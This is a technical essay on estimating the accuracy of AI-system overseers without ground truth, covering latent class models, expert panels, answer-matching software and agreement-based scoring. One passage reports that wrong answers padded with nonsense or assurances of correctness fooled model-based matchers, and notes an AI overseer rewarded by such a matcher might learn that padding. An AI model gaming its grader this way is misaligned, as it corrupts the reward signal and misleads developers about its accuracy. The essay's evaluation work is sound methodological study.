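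The error in J is fairly small here. If p is the share of partly right answers and the rest split equally between right and wrong, the model's J is 0.8·√(1 − p) and the true J is 0.8/(1 + p). The model overstates J most, in proportion, when a third of the answers are partly right (0.653 against a true 0.600). The overstatement disappears when about 62% are partly right, and above that the model understates J (0.358 against a true 0.444 at 80%). The individual error rates are further off. In the original example, the specificity is nine points too high if partly right counts as wrong, and the share of right answers is ten points off under either definition.

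### A strict and a lenient overseer

Comparisons between overseers can go wrong in a worse way. In this example, raters 2 and 3 are still the experts, and the overseer is either strict, accepting 20% of partly right answers, or lenient, accepting 80%. Both versions still accept 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones.

| | Strict overseer's J | Lenient overseer's J |
|---|---|---|
| Partly right counts as wrong | 0.767 | 0.567 |
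| Partly right counts as right | 0.567 | 0.767 |
| Two-class model | 0.718 | 0.718 |

The model gives the strict and lenient overseers the same score, even though a hospital that wants only fully correct answers should choose the strict one and someone collecting rough ideas should choose the lenient one. The score depends on the covariance between the overseer's verdicts and the experts'. The experts accept partly right answers at exactly their average rate of one half, so the overseer's verdicts on those answers don't affect the covariance.

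With other experts, the two overseers no longer tie, and the one whose marking habits match the experts' scores higher. If both experts are as strict as the strict overseer, the model gives the strict overseer a J of 0.77 and the lenient one 0.61. Two lenient experts reverse the figures. The panel's standard becomes the standard for scoring the overseers, though nobody chose it. Researchers can avoid some of this by telling the experts, before they see any answers, whether to count a partly right answer as right or wrong.

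### When the direction of the bias is known

John Uebersax proved in 1988 that, under two conditions, a latent class model whose classes differ from the true ones understates both a rater's false acceptance rate, α (one minus specificity), and its false rejection rate, β (one minus sensitivity). Spencer restated and extended the result in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008). Each rate has a fitted version, measured against the model's classes, and a true version, measured against the answers' real status.

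The first condition is that fitted α + fitted β is at most one, so that under the fitted model the rater does no worse than guessing. The estimates show whether this holds. The second condition, which can't be checked without knowing the truth, is that within each fitted class the verdicts are independent of an answer's true status. It holds if all the answers in a fitted class have the same probability of receiving each pattern of verdicts.

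The proof takes a few lines. Let w be the share of truly wrong answers that belong to the model's "right" class. By the second condition, raters accept those answers at the rate for the fitted right class, 1 − fitted β, and accept the remaining wrong answers at the rate fitted α. The true false acceptance rate is an average of the two:

true α = (1 − w)·fitted α + w·(1 − fitted β) = fitted α + w·(fitted J).

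The first condition says that fitted J is not negative, so true α cannot be below fitted α. The same argument, with v for the share of truly right answers in the model's "wrong" class, gives true β = fitted β + v·(fitted J). Subtracting both from one,

true J = (1 − w − v)·(fitted J).

The three-state example easily satisfies the first condition, since 0.142 + 0.142 = 0.284, but violates the second. Suppose partly right counts as wrong. Under the second condition, the rate at which raters accept truly right answers would be an average of the fitted rates 0.858 and 0.142, so it could not exceed 0.858, but the actual rate is 0.900. The fitted classes also aren't uniform, because clearly right answers share a class with lucky partly right ones. The guarantee therefore fails for one of the two error rates. The model understates false acceptances (0.142 against 0.233) but overstates false rejections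 (0.142 against 0.100). If partly right counts as right, the figures for false acceptances and false rejections swap.

In real data the inequality has often held. Spencer tabulates it for Pepe and Janes's three hearing tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives by the model | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False positives against the gold standard | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
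| False negatives by the model | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| False negatives against the gold standard | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |

Test 1 has a true J of 0.26 and a fitted J of 0.71. The second condition requires w to be the same for every test, which the table lets us check roughly. Solving the formula for w gives 38%, 36% and 38%. These values are close to equal, which suggests that all three tests were measuring some shared property that overlaps with hearing loss but is not identical to it.

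A survey example suggests what such a property might be. In *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) compared latent class estimates with university records for 954 alumni, who had answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The model estimated that the first and third questions missed 2.1% and 1.2% of the people with a D or an F. According to the records, they missed 26.2% and 25.0%. For the second question, which asked about an "unsatisfactory or failing" grade, the model's estimate was 45.1% and the rate according to the records was 59.0%.

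The same calculation for v gives 25%, 26% and 25%. About a quarter of the alumni with a bad grade were in the model's "no bad grade" class, whichever question one uses to work it out. The likeliest reading is that the fitted class consisted of people who would admit to a bad grade, or remembered one. The model still picked out the second question as by far the worst. It was useful for comparing questions and badly wrong about how good any of them was. (One of the six error rates went the other way, with false positives on the third question at 3.2% by the model and 2.9% by the records, a difference small enough to be chance.)

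An overseer and two experts could produce the same result if all three respond to whether an answer looks competent. The fitted class would then be "looks right", and each rater's J would measure how well that rater detects answers that look right.

#### Error rates that vary from item to item

Spencer's extension deals with raters whose error rates depend on features of the case. It allows a random effect, meaning an unmeasured influence such as difficulty, and a measured feature x, such as the length of an answer. The random effect must be unrelated to both the fitted class and the truth. The truth may affect the verdicts, and the distribution of x, only by way of the fitted class. And raters must do at least as well as guessing at every value of x. Under these conditions

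true α ≥ fitted α + min(0, A),

where A is a sum over the values of x. Each term is the false acceptance rate at that value, multiplied by how much more common the value is in the fitted right class than in the fitted wrong class. Researchers can estimate A from the verdicts. If it is zero or positive, the original inequality survives.

Spencer tried this on 271 criminal trials in four American jurisdictions, in which the judge privately recorded the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury each rated the strength of the evidence, which served as x. The model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have gone free, and that judges would have convicted 37%. A was −0.003 for juries, so 25% is close to a lower limit, but it was −0.18 for judges, whose true rate could be well below 37%. Spencer warns against generalising from these trials because they were a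 convenience sample.

Making answer quality the measured feature would not fix the three-state example. Quality determines whether an answer is right, so using it would violate the condition on x.

The result is also limited to error rates. A developer who knows that the model underestimates both rates still can't tell whether it underestimates the number of wrong answers that get through, because that number also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which the model may misestimate too. Spencer makes the same point about courts, where the traditional concern is the number of guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted. A latent class model could overestimate or underestimate that ratio.

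### Extra states in leptospirosis tests

Schofield and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing with no gold standard*, examined what happens when researchers fit a two-state model to a population with additional latent states. They started from an evaluation in Tanzania of quick tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. The estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence could all be substantially biased, and routine goodness-of-fit checks could not detect that the two-state assumption was violated. They describe this violation as realistic, which matters because any model can fail on a contrived example.

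Keddie (2024), in a doctoral thesis on diagnostic tests, describes two ways that more than two latent states can arise. A population may include people with symptoms, infected people without symptoms, people who have yet to develop symptoms, and uninfected people. Or the tests may measure different things, as in an earlier study where two of four tests measured the disease and the other two measured a proxy for it. Similarly, in oversight, answers can be right, repairable or beyond repair, and one expert may check a proof's conclusion while another checks its steps.

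The journal published Schofield and colleagues' paper with a rejoinder and two commentaries, one titled *Continued controversy in using latent class models*. According to Keddie, a commentary conceded the problems with dependence and with recovering the parameters, but argued that no other satisfactory method exists when every reference test is imperfect. Keddie agrees, provided that researchers state all their assumptions. She adds that the 2021 analysis covered only models that assume conditional independence, so nobody yet knew how well a two-state model that allows for dependence would perform when there are really three states.

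The defence has some force in medicine, where a laboratory may be unable to establish a patient's true condition. It is weaker for AI overseers, because a developer can often pay for a more careful check of a few dozen answers or include problems with known solutions. Either would reveal a J that is far too high.

Adding a third class is the other obvious response, but three accept-or-reject raters are too few to meet the Kruskal condition for it. Five are generally enough, because two pairs of them can each be treated as a single rater with four possible responses. Someone would then have to show that the middle class consists of partly right answers and not, for example, answers that are hard to read.

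### How much a fourth rater helps

The six spare numbers that come with a fourth rater make a goodness-of-fit test possible. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three published examples, with errors that were not independent, and checked whether the usual tests detected the dependence. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, the tests lacked the power to detect violations of independence large enough to matter.

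The standard tests also became unreliable when many patterns of verdicts had few or no cases, which is common with more than a handful of raters. A parametric bootstrap worked better. It generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model and checks whether the real data fit the model worse than the artificial data do. This corrects the test's threshold but doesn't make up for the lack of cases.

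The misfit in the three-state example is hard to detect. With a fourth rater identical to the others and 200 answers, the raters would split two against two on about 23 answers on average, while the best-fitting two-class model predicts about 19. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect the misfit in roughly one study out of seven. With 1,000 answers, it would detect it in about three out of five. The fourth rater hardly improves the estimate of J, which only falls from 0.716 to 0.708.

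If a model passes a goodness-of-fit test on a few hundred items, that is therefore very weak evidence that answers come in two kinds. Failure is informative, but the test can't distinguish a third kind of answer from a mistake that raters share.

### Panels that must say yes or no

Like latent class models, many medical studies and most of the oversight experiments with expert labels force answers into two categories, in their case by asking a panel to decide. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019) simulated such panels in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*. They varied the number and accuracy of the tests available to the panel, the accuracy of the new test under evaluation, and the prevalence of the disease. When the evidence left the panel uncertain, forcing a decision biased the new test's measured accuracy, and the size and direction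 of the bias depended on all of these factors.

Their paper also appears as a chapter of Jenniskens's thesis, *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, with a worked example. Of 1,000 people, 400 have a disease. The new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The panel knows the results of two other tests, one with 80% sensitivity and specificity and one with 90%, and all the tests err independently. From these figures, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of disease of 96% when both of the panel's tests are positive (300 people), 60% when only the better one is (120), 23% when only the weaker one is (140), and 2% when neither is (440).

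Suppose the panel reasons perfectly and diagnoses the disease whenever its probability is above one half. It then labels 420 people as ill, of whom 60 are healthy, and 580 as healthy, of whom 40 are ill. Against these labels, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%, which are nine and four points below the true values, even though the panel made no error of judgment.

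The panel makes the new test look worse than it is, unlike the latent class model in the three-state example. Scoring an overseer against a single fallible expert does the same to the overseer, for the same reason. Shared mistakes could reverse the bias.

### Asking for probabilities

Jenniskens and colleagues suggested that experts might give a probability for each case instead of a verdict, and called for empirical studies of whether this reduces the bias. Whether it does depends heavily on what the researcher then does with the probabilities. In the worked example, where the true values are 80% and 80%, five ways of using the same panel give these results:

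| Use of the panel's probabilities | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present if probability is at least 20% | 62% | 79% |
| Disease present if probability is at least 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Disease present if probability is at least 80% | 78% | 70% |
| Count each person as partly ill (at 60%, as 0.6 of an ill person) | 69% | 73% |
| Fit a line to the new test's results | 80% | 80% |

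Counting people fractionally does worse on both measures than a cut-off at one half. It treats the new test's result as unrelated to which of the uncertain people are ill, but a good test is positive more often for the ill ones.

The last row uses the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. Among people whose probability of disease is q, the new test should be positive at the rate

J·q + (1 − specificity).

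The rates in the four groups are 77.6%, 56.0%, 33.7% and 21.1%, which lie on a straight line. Extending the line to q = 1 gives the sensitivity, 80%, and extending it to q = 0 gives the false positive rate, 20%. To do the same for an overseer, one would plot its acceptance rate against the experts' probability that each answer is right.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that 60% of the answers rated at 60% are right. Overconfident experts spread their probabilities too widely, which flattens the line and lowers the estimate of J. The overseer's errors must also be independent of the experts' evidence. If the same confident tone misleads both the overseer and the experts, the line becomes too steep and the estimate of J is too high.

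*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025), in *BMC Medical Research Methodology*, is the largest test of probabilistic panels so far, with 1,944 simulated scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times. Panels of two, three or ten experts gave probabilities based on four tests. In some scenarios the experts differed randomly or systematically, and some panels included an overconfident expert whose estimates lay halfway between a sensible value and certainty. The panel's combined estimate was the minimum, median, mean or maximum of its members' probabilities.

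The new test's true sensitivity was 80%. Estimates across the scenarios ranged from 63.3% to 76.7% when half the patients had the disease, and from 48.5% to 73.3% when a fifth had it. The specificity results are harder to interpret because the abstract gives the true value as 70% and the methods section gives it as 80%. Adding experts or patients did not reduce the average error. The mean squared error in sensitivity was 0.007, or a typical error of about eight percentage points, whether the panel had two members or ten. Better evidence did help, with estimates of 60.1% to 77.4% from four tests with 80% sensitivity and specificity, compared with 48.5% to 73.4% from four tests at 70%.

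Every scenario ended by cutting the panel's combined probability at 20%, 50% or 80% to label the patient ill or healthy, so these discouraging results don't show how well probabilities work without a cut-off. The simulation therefore tested the first three rows of the table above, and its results agree with them. The mean squared error in sensitivity was largest at the 20% cut-off (0.014) and smallest at 80% (0.002). A low cut-off puts many healthy people in the "ill" group, and when a good test correctly calls them negative, each counts as a miss. More experts didn't help because ten people looking at the same four inconclusive results are still uncertain, and the cut-off still mislabels some patients. The overconfident expert reduced the average error from 0.0067 to 0.0054 but nearly doubled the error in the worst case.

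The simulation is good evidence against collecting probabilities and then cutting them at a threshold, but it provides little evidence about methods that keep the probabilities. Jenniskens's thesis applies probabilistic methods to real data, using a panel's estimates from a study of sepsis in the emergency room.

The 2019 study deliberately leaves out degrees of severity and considers only a panel's uncertainty about whether a single, well-defined disease is present. With open-ended answers, an expert who writes "50%" next to an AI system's answer may mean that she cannot tell whether it is right, or that she is certain it is half right. In the three-state example, if experts gave every partly right answer 50% in the second sense, the result would be a perfectly straight line, from which the overseer's sensitivity and specificity would be estimated at 0.90 each, its rates on the clear-cut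 answers alone. A panel would have to report its certainty separately from the answer's quality, and because quality is a position on a scale, it calls for a continuous model.

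## Can matching against a reference answer stand in for truth?

Many evaluations of AI systems use a reference answer written in advance instead of panels or scales. A free-text answer counts as right if it means the same thing as the reference, so every answer again falls into one of two classes, match or no match. But the matcher that compares the two texts also makes errors, and these affect the overseer's score.

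Most of the evidence about matchers comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding answers that a matcher accepts. The figures therefore describe answers written by AI models, and human overseers may phrase theirs differently.

### From a written answer to a match

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The matcher first extracts the final answer. A long response can contain several candidates, including intermediate results and first attempts that the writer later withdrew, so the matcher picks the one that best fits the question. It then normalises the answer by repairing small syntax errors, standardising notation, simplifying algebra and reconciling units. Finally, it compares the result with the reference and outputs match or no match. Formulas match if their normalised forms are identical, and prose matches if its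 measured similarity to the reference exceeds a threshold.

Extracting the final answer from a response is often not trivial. Many programs look for a fixed pattern, such as a box around the answer, and can fail on long responses that change course. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on a set of mathematics problems by up to ten points.

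Suppose a gardener cuts 27 metres of rope into seven equal pieces, and the question is how long each piece is. The reference answer is "27/7 m". One overseer writes "3.86 m" and another writes "27/7".

| Matcher | "3.86 m" | "27/7" |
|---|---|---|
| String rule | No match | Match only if the rule strips units |
| Symbolic comparison | No match, unless the program tolerates rounding | Match only if the program ignores the missing unit |
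| Prompted language model | Probably a match, depending on the instructions | Probably a match if the model sees the question |
| Trained verifier | Depends on how its training labels treated rounding | Depends on how its training labels treated units |

A string rule compares characters after tidying up spaces and brackets. Symbolic comparison treats the answers as mathematical objects and subtracts one from the other. Here the difference is 1/350 of a metre, which is small but not zero. Some programs therefore allow a tolerance. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested one that allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. Under that rule, "3.857" would pass, but "3.86" would fail because it is off by about seven parts in 10,000.

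A prompted model is a general language model instructed to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used two versions of such instructions in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Both use "mathematically equivalent" as the criterion, which a strict reader could take to exclude rounding. One version also leaves out the question, so the model couldn't know that the question had already specified the unit.

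A trained verifier is a language model that has learned from labelled pairs of answers to judge whether an answer matches the reference. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 43,204 examples. GPT-4o labelled each example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the examples where the two labels disagreed.

### What matcher errors do to a score

Let A be the overseer's true accuracy, s the probability that the matcher accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The observed match rate M is then

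M = A·s + (1 − A)·f = f + (s − f)·A.

This is the earlier formula for an overseer's acceptance rate, applied to the matcher, and s − f is the matcher's J.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied training with matchers that err in both directions. According to Gupta and Joshi, their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Their model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With these error rates, the formula gives:

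| Overseer's true accuracy | Match rate with the rule | Match rate with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

At 80% the two matchers give nearly the same score, and the model's is slightly closer to the truth. But the model halves the differences between overseers, while the rule shrinks them by only a tenth, so the rule is clearly better here for choosing between overseers.

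That assumes the matcher has the same error rates for every overseer, which is doubtful. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based matcher accepted a smaller share of the right answers from stronger reasoning models than from weaker ones. Suppose one overseer is right on 80% of items and the matcher accepts 86% of those answers, while another is right on 75% and the matcher accepts 95%. If the matcher accepts no wrong answers, the better overseer scores 69% and the worse one 71%. Correcting these scores requires estimating s and f for each overseer, which a later section discusses.

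### What a mismatch can mean

When an answer doesn't match the reference, the overseer may be wrong, the matcher may have missed that the two are equivalent, or the reference may be wrong or list only one of several right answers. All of these cases look the same in the data.

In an invented example, an overseer answers 200 questions and gets 160 right. The matcher accepts 90% of the answers equivalent to the reference and no others.

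| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Match | 126 |
| No match because the overseer is wrong | 40 |
| No match because the matcher missed an equivalence | 14 |
| No match because the reference omits the overseer's right answer | 12 |
| No match because the reference is wrong and the overseer is right | 8 |

The overseer scores 63% instead of 80%, and nearly half the mismatches aren't caused by its own errors. A perfect matcher would raise the score only to 70%, because the errors in the references would remain.

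A wrong reference can also reward an overseer. Suppose each question has one right answer, the reference is wrong on a share e of items, and an overseer who is also wrong on such an item repeats the same mistake with probability h. If the reference's errors are unrelated to whether the overseer is right, a perfect matcher gives

M = (1 − e)·A + e·(1 − A)·h.

An overseer that never erred would therefore score 1 − e. An overseer that had learned from the same textbook as whoever wrote the references would have a high h and would get credit for shared mistakes.

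A faulty reference takes more work to find than a missed equivalence. Somebody can spot a missed equivalence by reading the two answers side by side, but to find a faulty reference they have to solve the problem again, preferably without seeing either answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which 16.4% of a model's apparently wrong answers turned out to be right. Incomplete references and failed equivalence checks were both to blame. In another sample, of questions to translate into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Gupta and Joshi also put the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on the steps of mathematical solutions.

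When overseers accept or reject an AI system's answers, the reference and its matcher can together serve as another rater in a latent class model, as an answer key can with multiple-choice questions. A match counts as acceptance, so this rater's sensitivity falls when the reference is wrong, when it leaves out right answers, or when the matcher misses an equivalent answer. If the 200 answers in the example came from an AI system, the rater would accept 126 of the 160 right answers, a sensitivity of 79%, and the model could estimate this along with the other error rates. Conditional independence would fail if a human expert and the matcher both rejected right answers in unfamiliar forms.

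### How often matchers err

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based matchers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the matcher accepts (s in the formula). The figures come from Huang and colleagues, who ran three widely used programs on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four datasets. On the hardest dataset for the programs, recall was 0.78 to 0.88. On general science questions, recall was 0.35 to 0.58, although precision stayed at 0.98 or above. One program rejected the right answer 45° where the reference had π/4.

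High precision does not guarantee a low f, because precision also depends on how many answers are right. If P is precision,

f = s·(1 − P)/P·A/(1 − A).

With precision P = 0.99 and s = 0.88, the matcher accepts 3.6% of wrong answers if 80% of all answers are right, and 17% if 95% are right. Precision alone would not reveal this difference, because it is 0.99 in both cases.

GPT-4o produced the truth labels in this study by comparing each answer with its reference. Two people repeated the task on 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. Their agreement supports the figures as measurements of missed equivalences, but the study couldn't detect wrong references because GPT-4o and both people used the same ones.

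The survey also cites *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based program were in fact correct. A model had written four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The researchers counted a rejected answer as correct only if two other language models agreed that it was. They checked 200 of the answers counted as correct by hand, and 199 were right.

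The figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although the paper's abstract gives it as over 38% of "model-generated responses". The share of right answers that the program rejected must be much smaller. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if nearly all the accepted answers were right and few responses lacked a properly marked final answer, the program rejected about one right answer in ten, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

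Xin avoided truth labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection of a rewrite was an error. Four configurations of widely used matching software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Stray spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one of these two configurations. Another program accepted every rewrite for which it returned a result, but it crashed or returned nothing on the other 12.7%.

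These percentages are not error rates for ordinary answers, because real writers produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. The programs' scores aren't fully comparable either, since Xin tested each program only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. Still, if adding a full stop can turn a match into a mismatch, a published score means little without the matcher's name and settings.

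Model-based matchers do much better on tests built from difficult cases. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, compared several kinds on four benchmarks, including these two:

| Matcher | VerifyBench | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6% | 46.7% |
| Math-Verify (symbolic) | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| xVerify-8B (trained verifier) | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini (prompted model) | 96.3% | 86.8% |
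| AutoVerifier (prompted model plus code) | 96.8% | 89.9% |

*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCI-VerifyBench, a deliberately hard benchmark. It favours answers on which language models disagreed with each other or with human experts, and includes only those on which the experts agreed. GPT-5 judged 84.9% of these answers correctly overall, but only 74.6% in physics. By contrast, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy above 95% for all their verifiers on their own test sets. A matcher's accuracy thus depends heavily on the answers it compares, and researchers should measure it on answers like those of their own overseers.

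### Why rules tend to reject and models tend to accept

A rule-based checker returns a match only when it can derive one, so it rejects any answer that it can't parse or whose form its rules don't cover. A wrong number rarely equals the right one by accident, so nearly all of the checker's errors are rejections of correct answers. Cai and colleagues point out that such a checker may even reject 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.

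A language model judges more loosely whether two answers seem to agree. It can recognise equivalences that no programmer foresaw, but irrelevant text can change its verdict. Huang and colleagues submitted wrong answers padded with nonsense, stray symbols or assurances that the answer was correct. With one kind of padding, a small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers. Verifiers trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted at most about 1%. An overseer has no reason to write such padding in an ordinary experiment, but an AI overseer might learn to if its training reward came from the matcher.

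There are exceptions in both directions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a matcher checks and who built it matter more than whether it is a rule or a model. The program with a tolerance of one part in 10,000 rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Accepting an answer that is off by one may be harmless for a length in millimetres, but it is wrong when the question asks for an exact count.

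Some models instead reject many right answers. Gupta and Joshi mention that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a small reasoning model rejected 22% to 28% of right answers in mathematics, more than the symbolic programs did, apparently because it overcomplicated easy comparisons.

Combining rule-based and model-based checks can help. Huang and colleagues applied a rule first, then used a model to check only the answers the rule rejected. On the dataset with the lowest recall, adding a trained verifier raised recall from 0.88 to 0.96 and left precision at 0.99. But the model can only add acceptances, so this arrangement can never lower f.

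### Equivalence as a convention

A gardener would accept "3.86 m" as a right answer to the rope question, but a teacher who had asked for an exact fraction would not. Both know that 3.86 is 27/7 rounded, so more mathematics won't settle their disagreement.

Researchers make such choices when they label data. Zheng and colleagues' experts treated two answers as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. Read literally, that rule excludes "3.86", because nobody can recover 27/7 from it. Xu and colleagues count 85.71 as wrongly rejected where the reference was 600/7, and 1.3% where it was 1.27%. The two studies would apparently label the rope answer differently, and part of the 38.5% depends on accepting rounded answers as correct.

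Zhao and colleagues built AutoVerifier around this problem. The system collects cases in which a matcher disagrees with the labels, groups those that recur, and drafts a rule for each group with conditions and exceptions. It turns a rule into code only if the rule introduces no new errors on a practice set of 5,000 examples. The unstated conventions that it has to recover include these:

- **Tolerance.** 1 + 3.14 is a wrong answer for 1 + π in an exact calculation, but can be acceptable in an applied problem.
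- **Units.** A bare "6.79" matches "6.79 Nm" if the question asks for newton metres and the response gives a single final number.
- **Completeness.** If a question asks who created something, a description of how to look it up doesn't count, however sensible it is.

Even ignoring capital letters is a convention. It is harmless for most names, but AaCCRr and AaCCrr are different genotypes.

The coded rules decided 32% of the benchmark items, always in agreement with the labels, and raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, so some of the gain comes from following the annotators' conventions. A researcher with stricter standards might find that the improved matcher did worse. When Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand, they attributed 27 to the matcher and 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity, which better matching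 software can do little to fix.

Conventions also affect how overseers compare. If the matcher accepts only exact fractions, an engineer who habitually rounds will score below an equally able mathematician. The simplest protection is to state the required precision, units and completeness in the question, so that overseers can follow the convention and a departure from it is a real error. This works less well for longer answers. Xu and colleagues accept "odd" for "any odd number of participants", but no general instruction could specify how much detail a diagnosis or a criticism of a proof must include. Comparing overseers' answers with one another, the subject of the next section, removes the need for a reference but still requires a convention for when two answers are the same.

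### The same conclusion for different reasons

Most matchers check only the final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a choice about what counts as right. If a right answer should also rest on valid reasoning, a matcher makes an error when it accepts a final answer that was correct by luck.

How much luck matters depends on the kind of question. Suppose an overseer reasons soundly to the right conclusion on 60% of items, and otherwise reaches it by faulty reasoning with probability g. The share of its right conclusions that rest on faulty reasoning is

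0.4·g / (0.6 + 0.4·g).

For a yes-or-no verdict, g might be one half, so the share is 25%. For a number such as 27/7, g might be 0.02, so the share is about 1%. Checking the reasoning is therefore most useful when the conclusion contains little information, as with an overseer's verdict to accept or reject. In *FindTheFlaws*, for example, programmers were much better at judging whether an explanation was sound than at naming the reference error.

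Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on how they will be used. Suppose two reviewers reject the same proof, one because of its fourth step and the other because of its sixth. Their answers are equivalent if the developer discards rejected proofs, but not if somebody is going to repair the proof, because one reviewer may send the repairer to a step that was fine.

Requiring an overseer's reasoning to match the reference's would be too strict. Two people can solve a problem by different valid methods, and a flawed proof can have two real gaps when the reference names only one. An overseer who found the other gap would be marked wrong because the reference is incomplete. A fairer rule is to match the conclusions and then judge whether the overseer's reasoning is sound. Matching can't establish soundness, because someone has to check whether the step the overseer objects to really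 fails.

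## Can overseers be scored from agreement among free-form answers alone?

Without a reference answer, researchers can still compare raters' answers with one another. Agreement is harder to recognise in free text than in multiple choice, but it is much stronger evidence of truth, because two people who err independently rarely write the same wrong answer.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two raters are each right on 60% of questions, independently of each other. On two-option questions, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, and when both are wrong they must pick the same option. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and the shared answer is right in 69% of those cases.

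Suppose the raters instead write their own answers to questions that each have one right answer, and let h be the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If h is 0.05, the raters share a wrong answer on 0.8% of questions, and a shared answer is right 98% of the time. Even if each rater is right only 40% of the time, their shared answers are right 90% of the time.

Scoring gets simpler too. If A₁ and A₂ are two raters' accuracies, they agree at the rate

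g₁₂ = A₁·A₂ + h·(1 − A₁)·(1 − A₂).

When h is close to zero the last term disappears, and three raters' agreement rates give

A₁² = g₁₂·g₁₃ / g₂₃.

This has the same form as the earlier equation for J, but it gives accuracy directly and doesn't involve π. If the three pairs agree on 56%, 48% and 42% of questions, the raters' accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%.

Shared mistakes distort these figures. If h were 0.5 for the same raters, the pairs would agree on 59%, 52% and 48% of questions, and the formula would give accuracies of 80%, 74% and 65%. The best rater's score hardly changes, but the weaker two score too high because the formula counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

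Differences in question difficulty also inflate the scores. If three raters are each right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 30% of the hard half, their overall accuracy is 60%. Even if their wrong answers never coincide, any two of them agree on 45% of questions, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 67%. The estimate is too high because the raters tend to be right on the same questions, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

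### A restaurant for wrong answers

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Control*, built a model that allows for both problems. It covers questions with unlimited possible answers, exactly one of which is right. A worker with error parameter γ answers a question of difficulty d, between zero and one, correctly with probability

a = (1 − d)^γ.

On a question of difficulty 0.5, a worker with γ = 1 is right half the time, and a worker with γ = 2 is right a quarter of the time.

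Wrong answers follow a Chinese restaurant process, a standard statistical model in which a wrong answer is more likely to be repeated the more workers have already given it. If n workers have already erred and k of them gave a particular wrong answer, the next worker who errs repeats it with probability k/(n + θ) and gives a new wrong answer with probability θ/(n + θ). The workers don't see one another's answers, so the repetition represents a common cause of error, as when many people look for a chief executive's mobile number and find the company's main number.

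Lin and colleagues call θ the bandwagon coefficient. The name is slightly misleading, since a higher θ means that wrong answers agree less often. The second worker to err repeats the first one's wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + θ). The order in which workers answer doesn't affect the probabilities in this process, so the same figure applies to any two workers who err. This probability is the h in the previous formulas, so θ = 19 gives h = 0.05 and θ = 1 gives h = 0.5.

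From here it takes one step to find when a wrong answer becomes more popular than the right one. Suppose all workers are equally skilled and somebody has already erred. The next worker errs with probability 1 − a, and in that case gives the first-seen wrong answer with an expected probability of 1/(1 + θ). This answer is likelier than the right one if

(1 − a)/(1 + θ) > a, which is the same as θ < (1 − 2a)/a.

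With an accuracy of 0.4, the threshold for θ is 0.5. If θ is 0.3, for example, the next worker gives the first-seen wrong answer with probability 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, and the right answer with probability 0.40. When workers are right at least half the time, the threshold is zero or negative, so the problem can't arise. Lin and colleagues set θ to 1 for all the tasks their program ran, and at that value the problem arises only if accuracy falls below one third.

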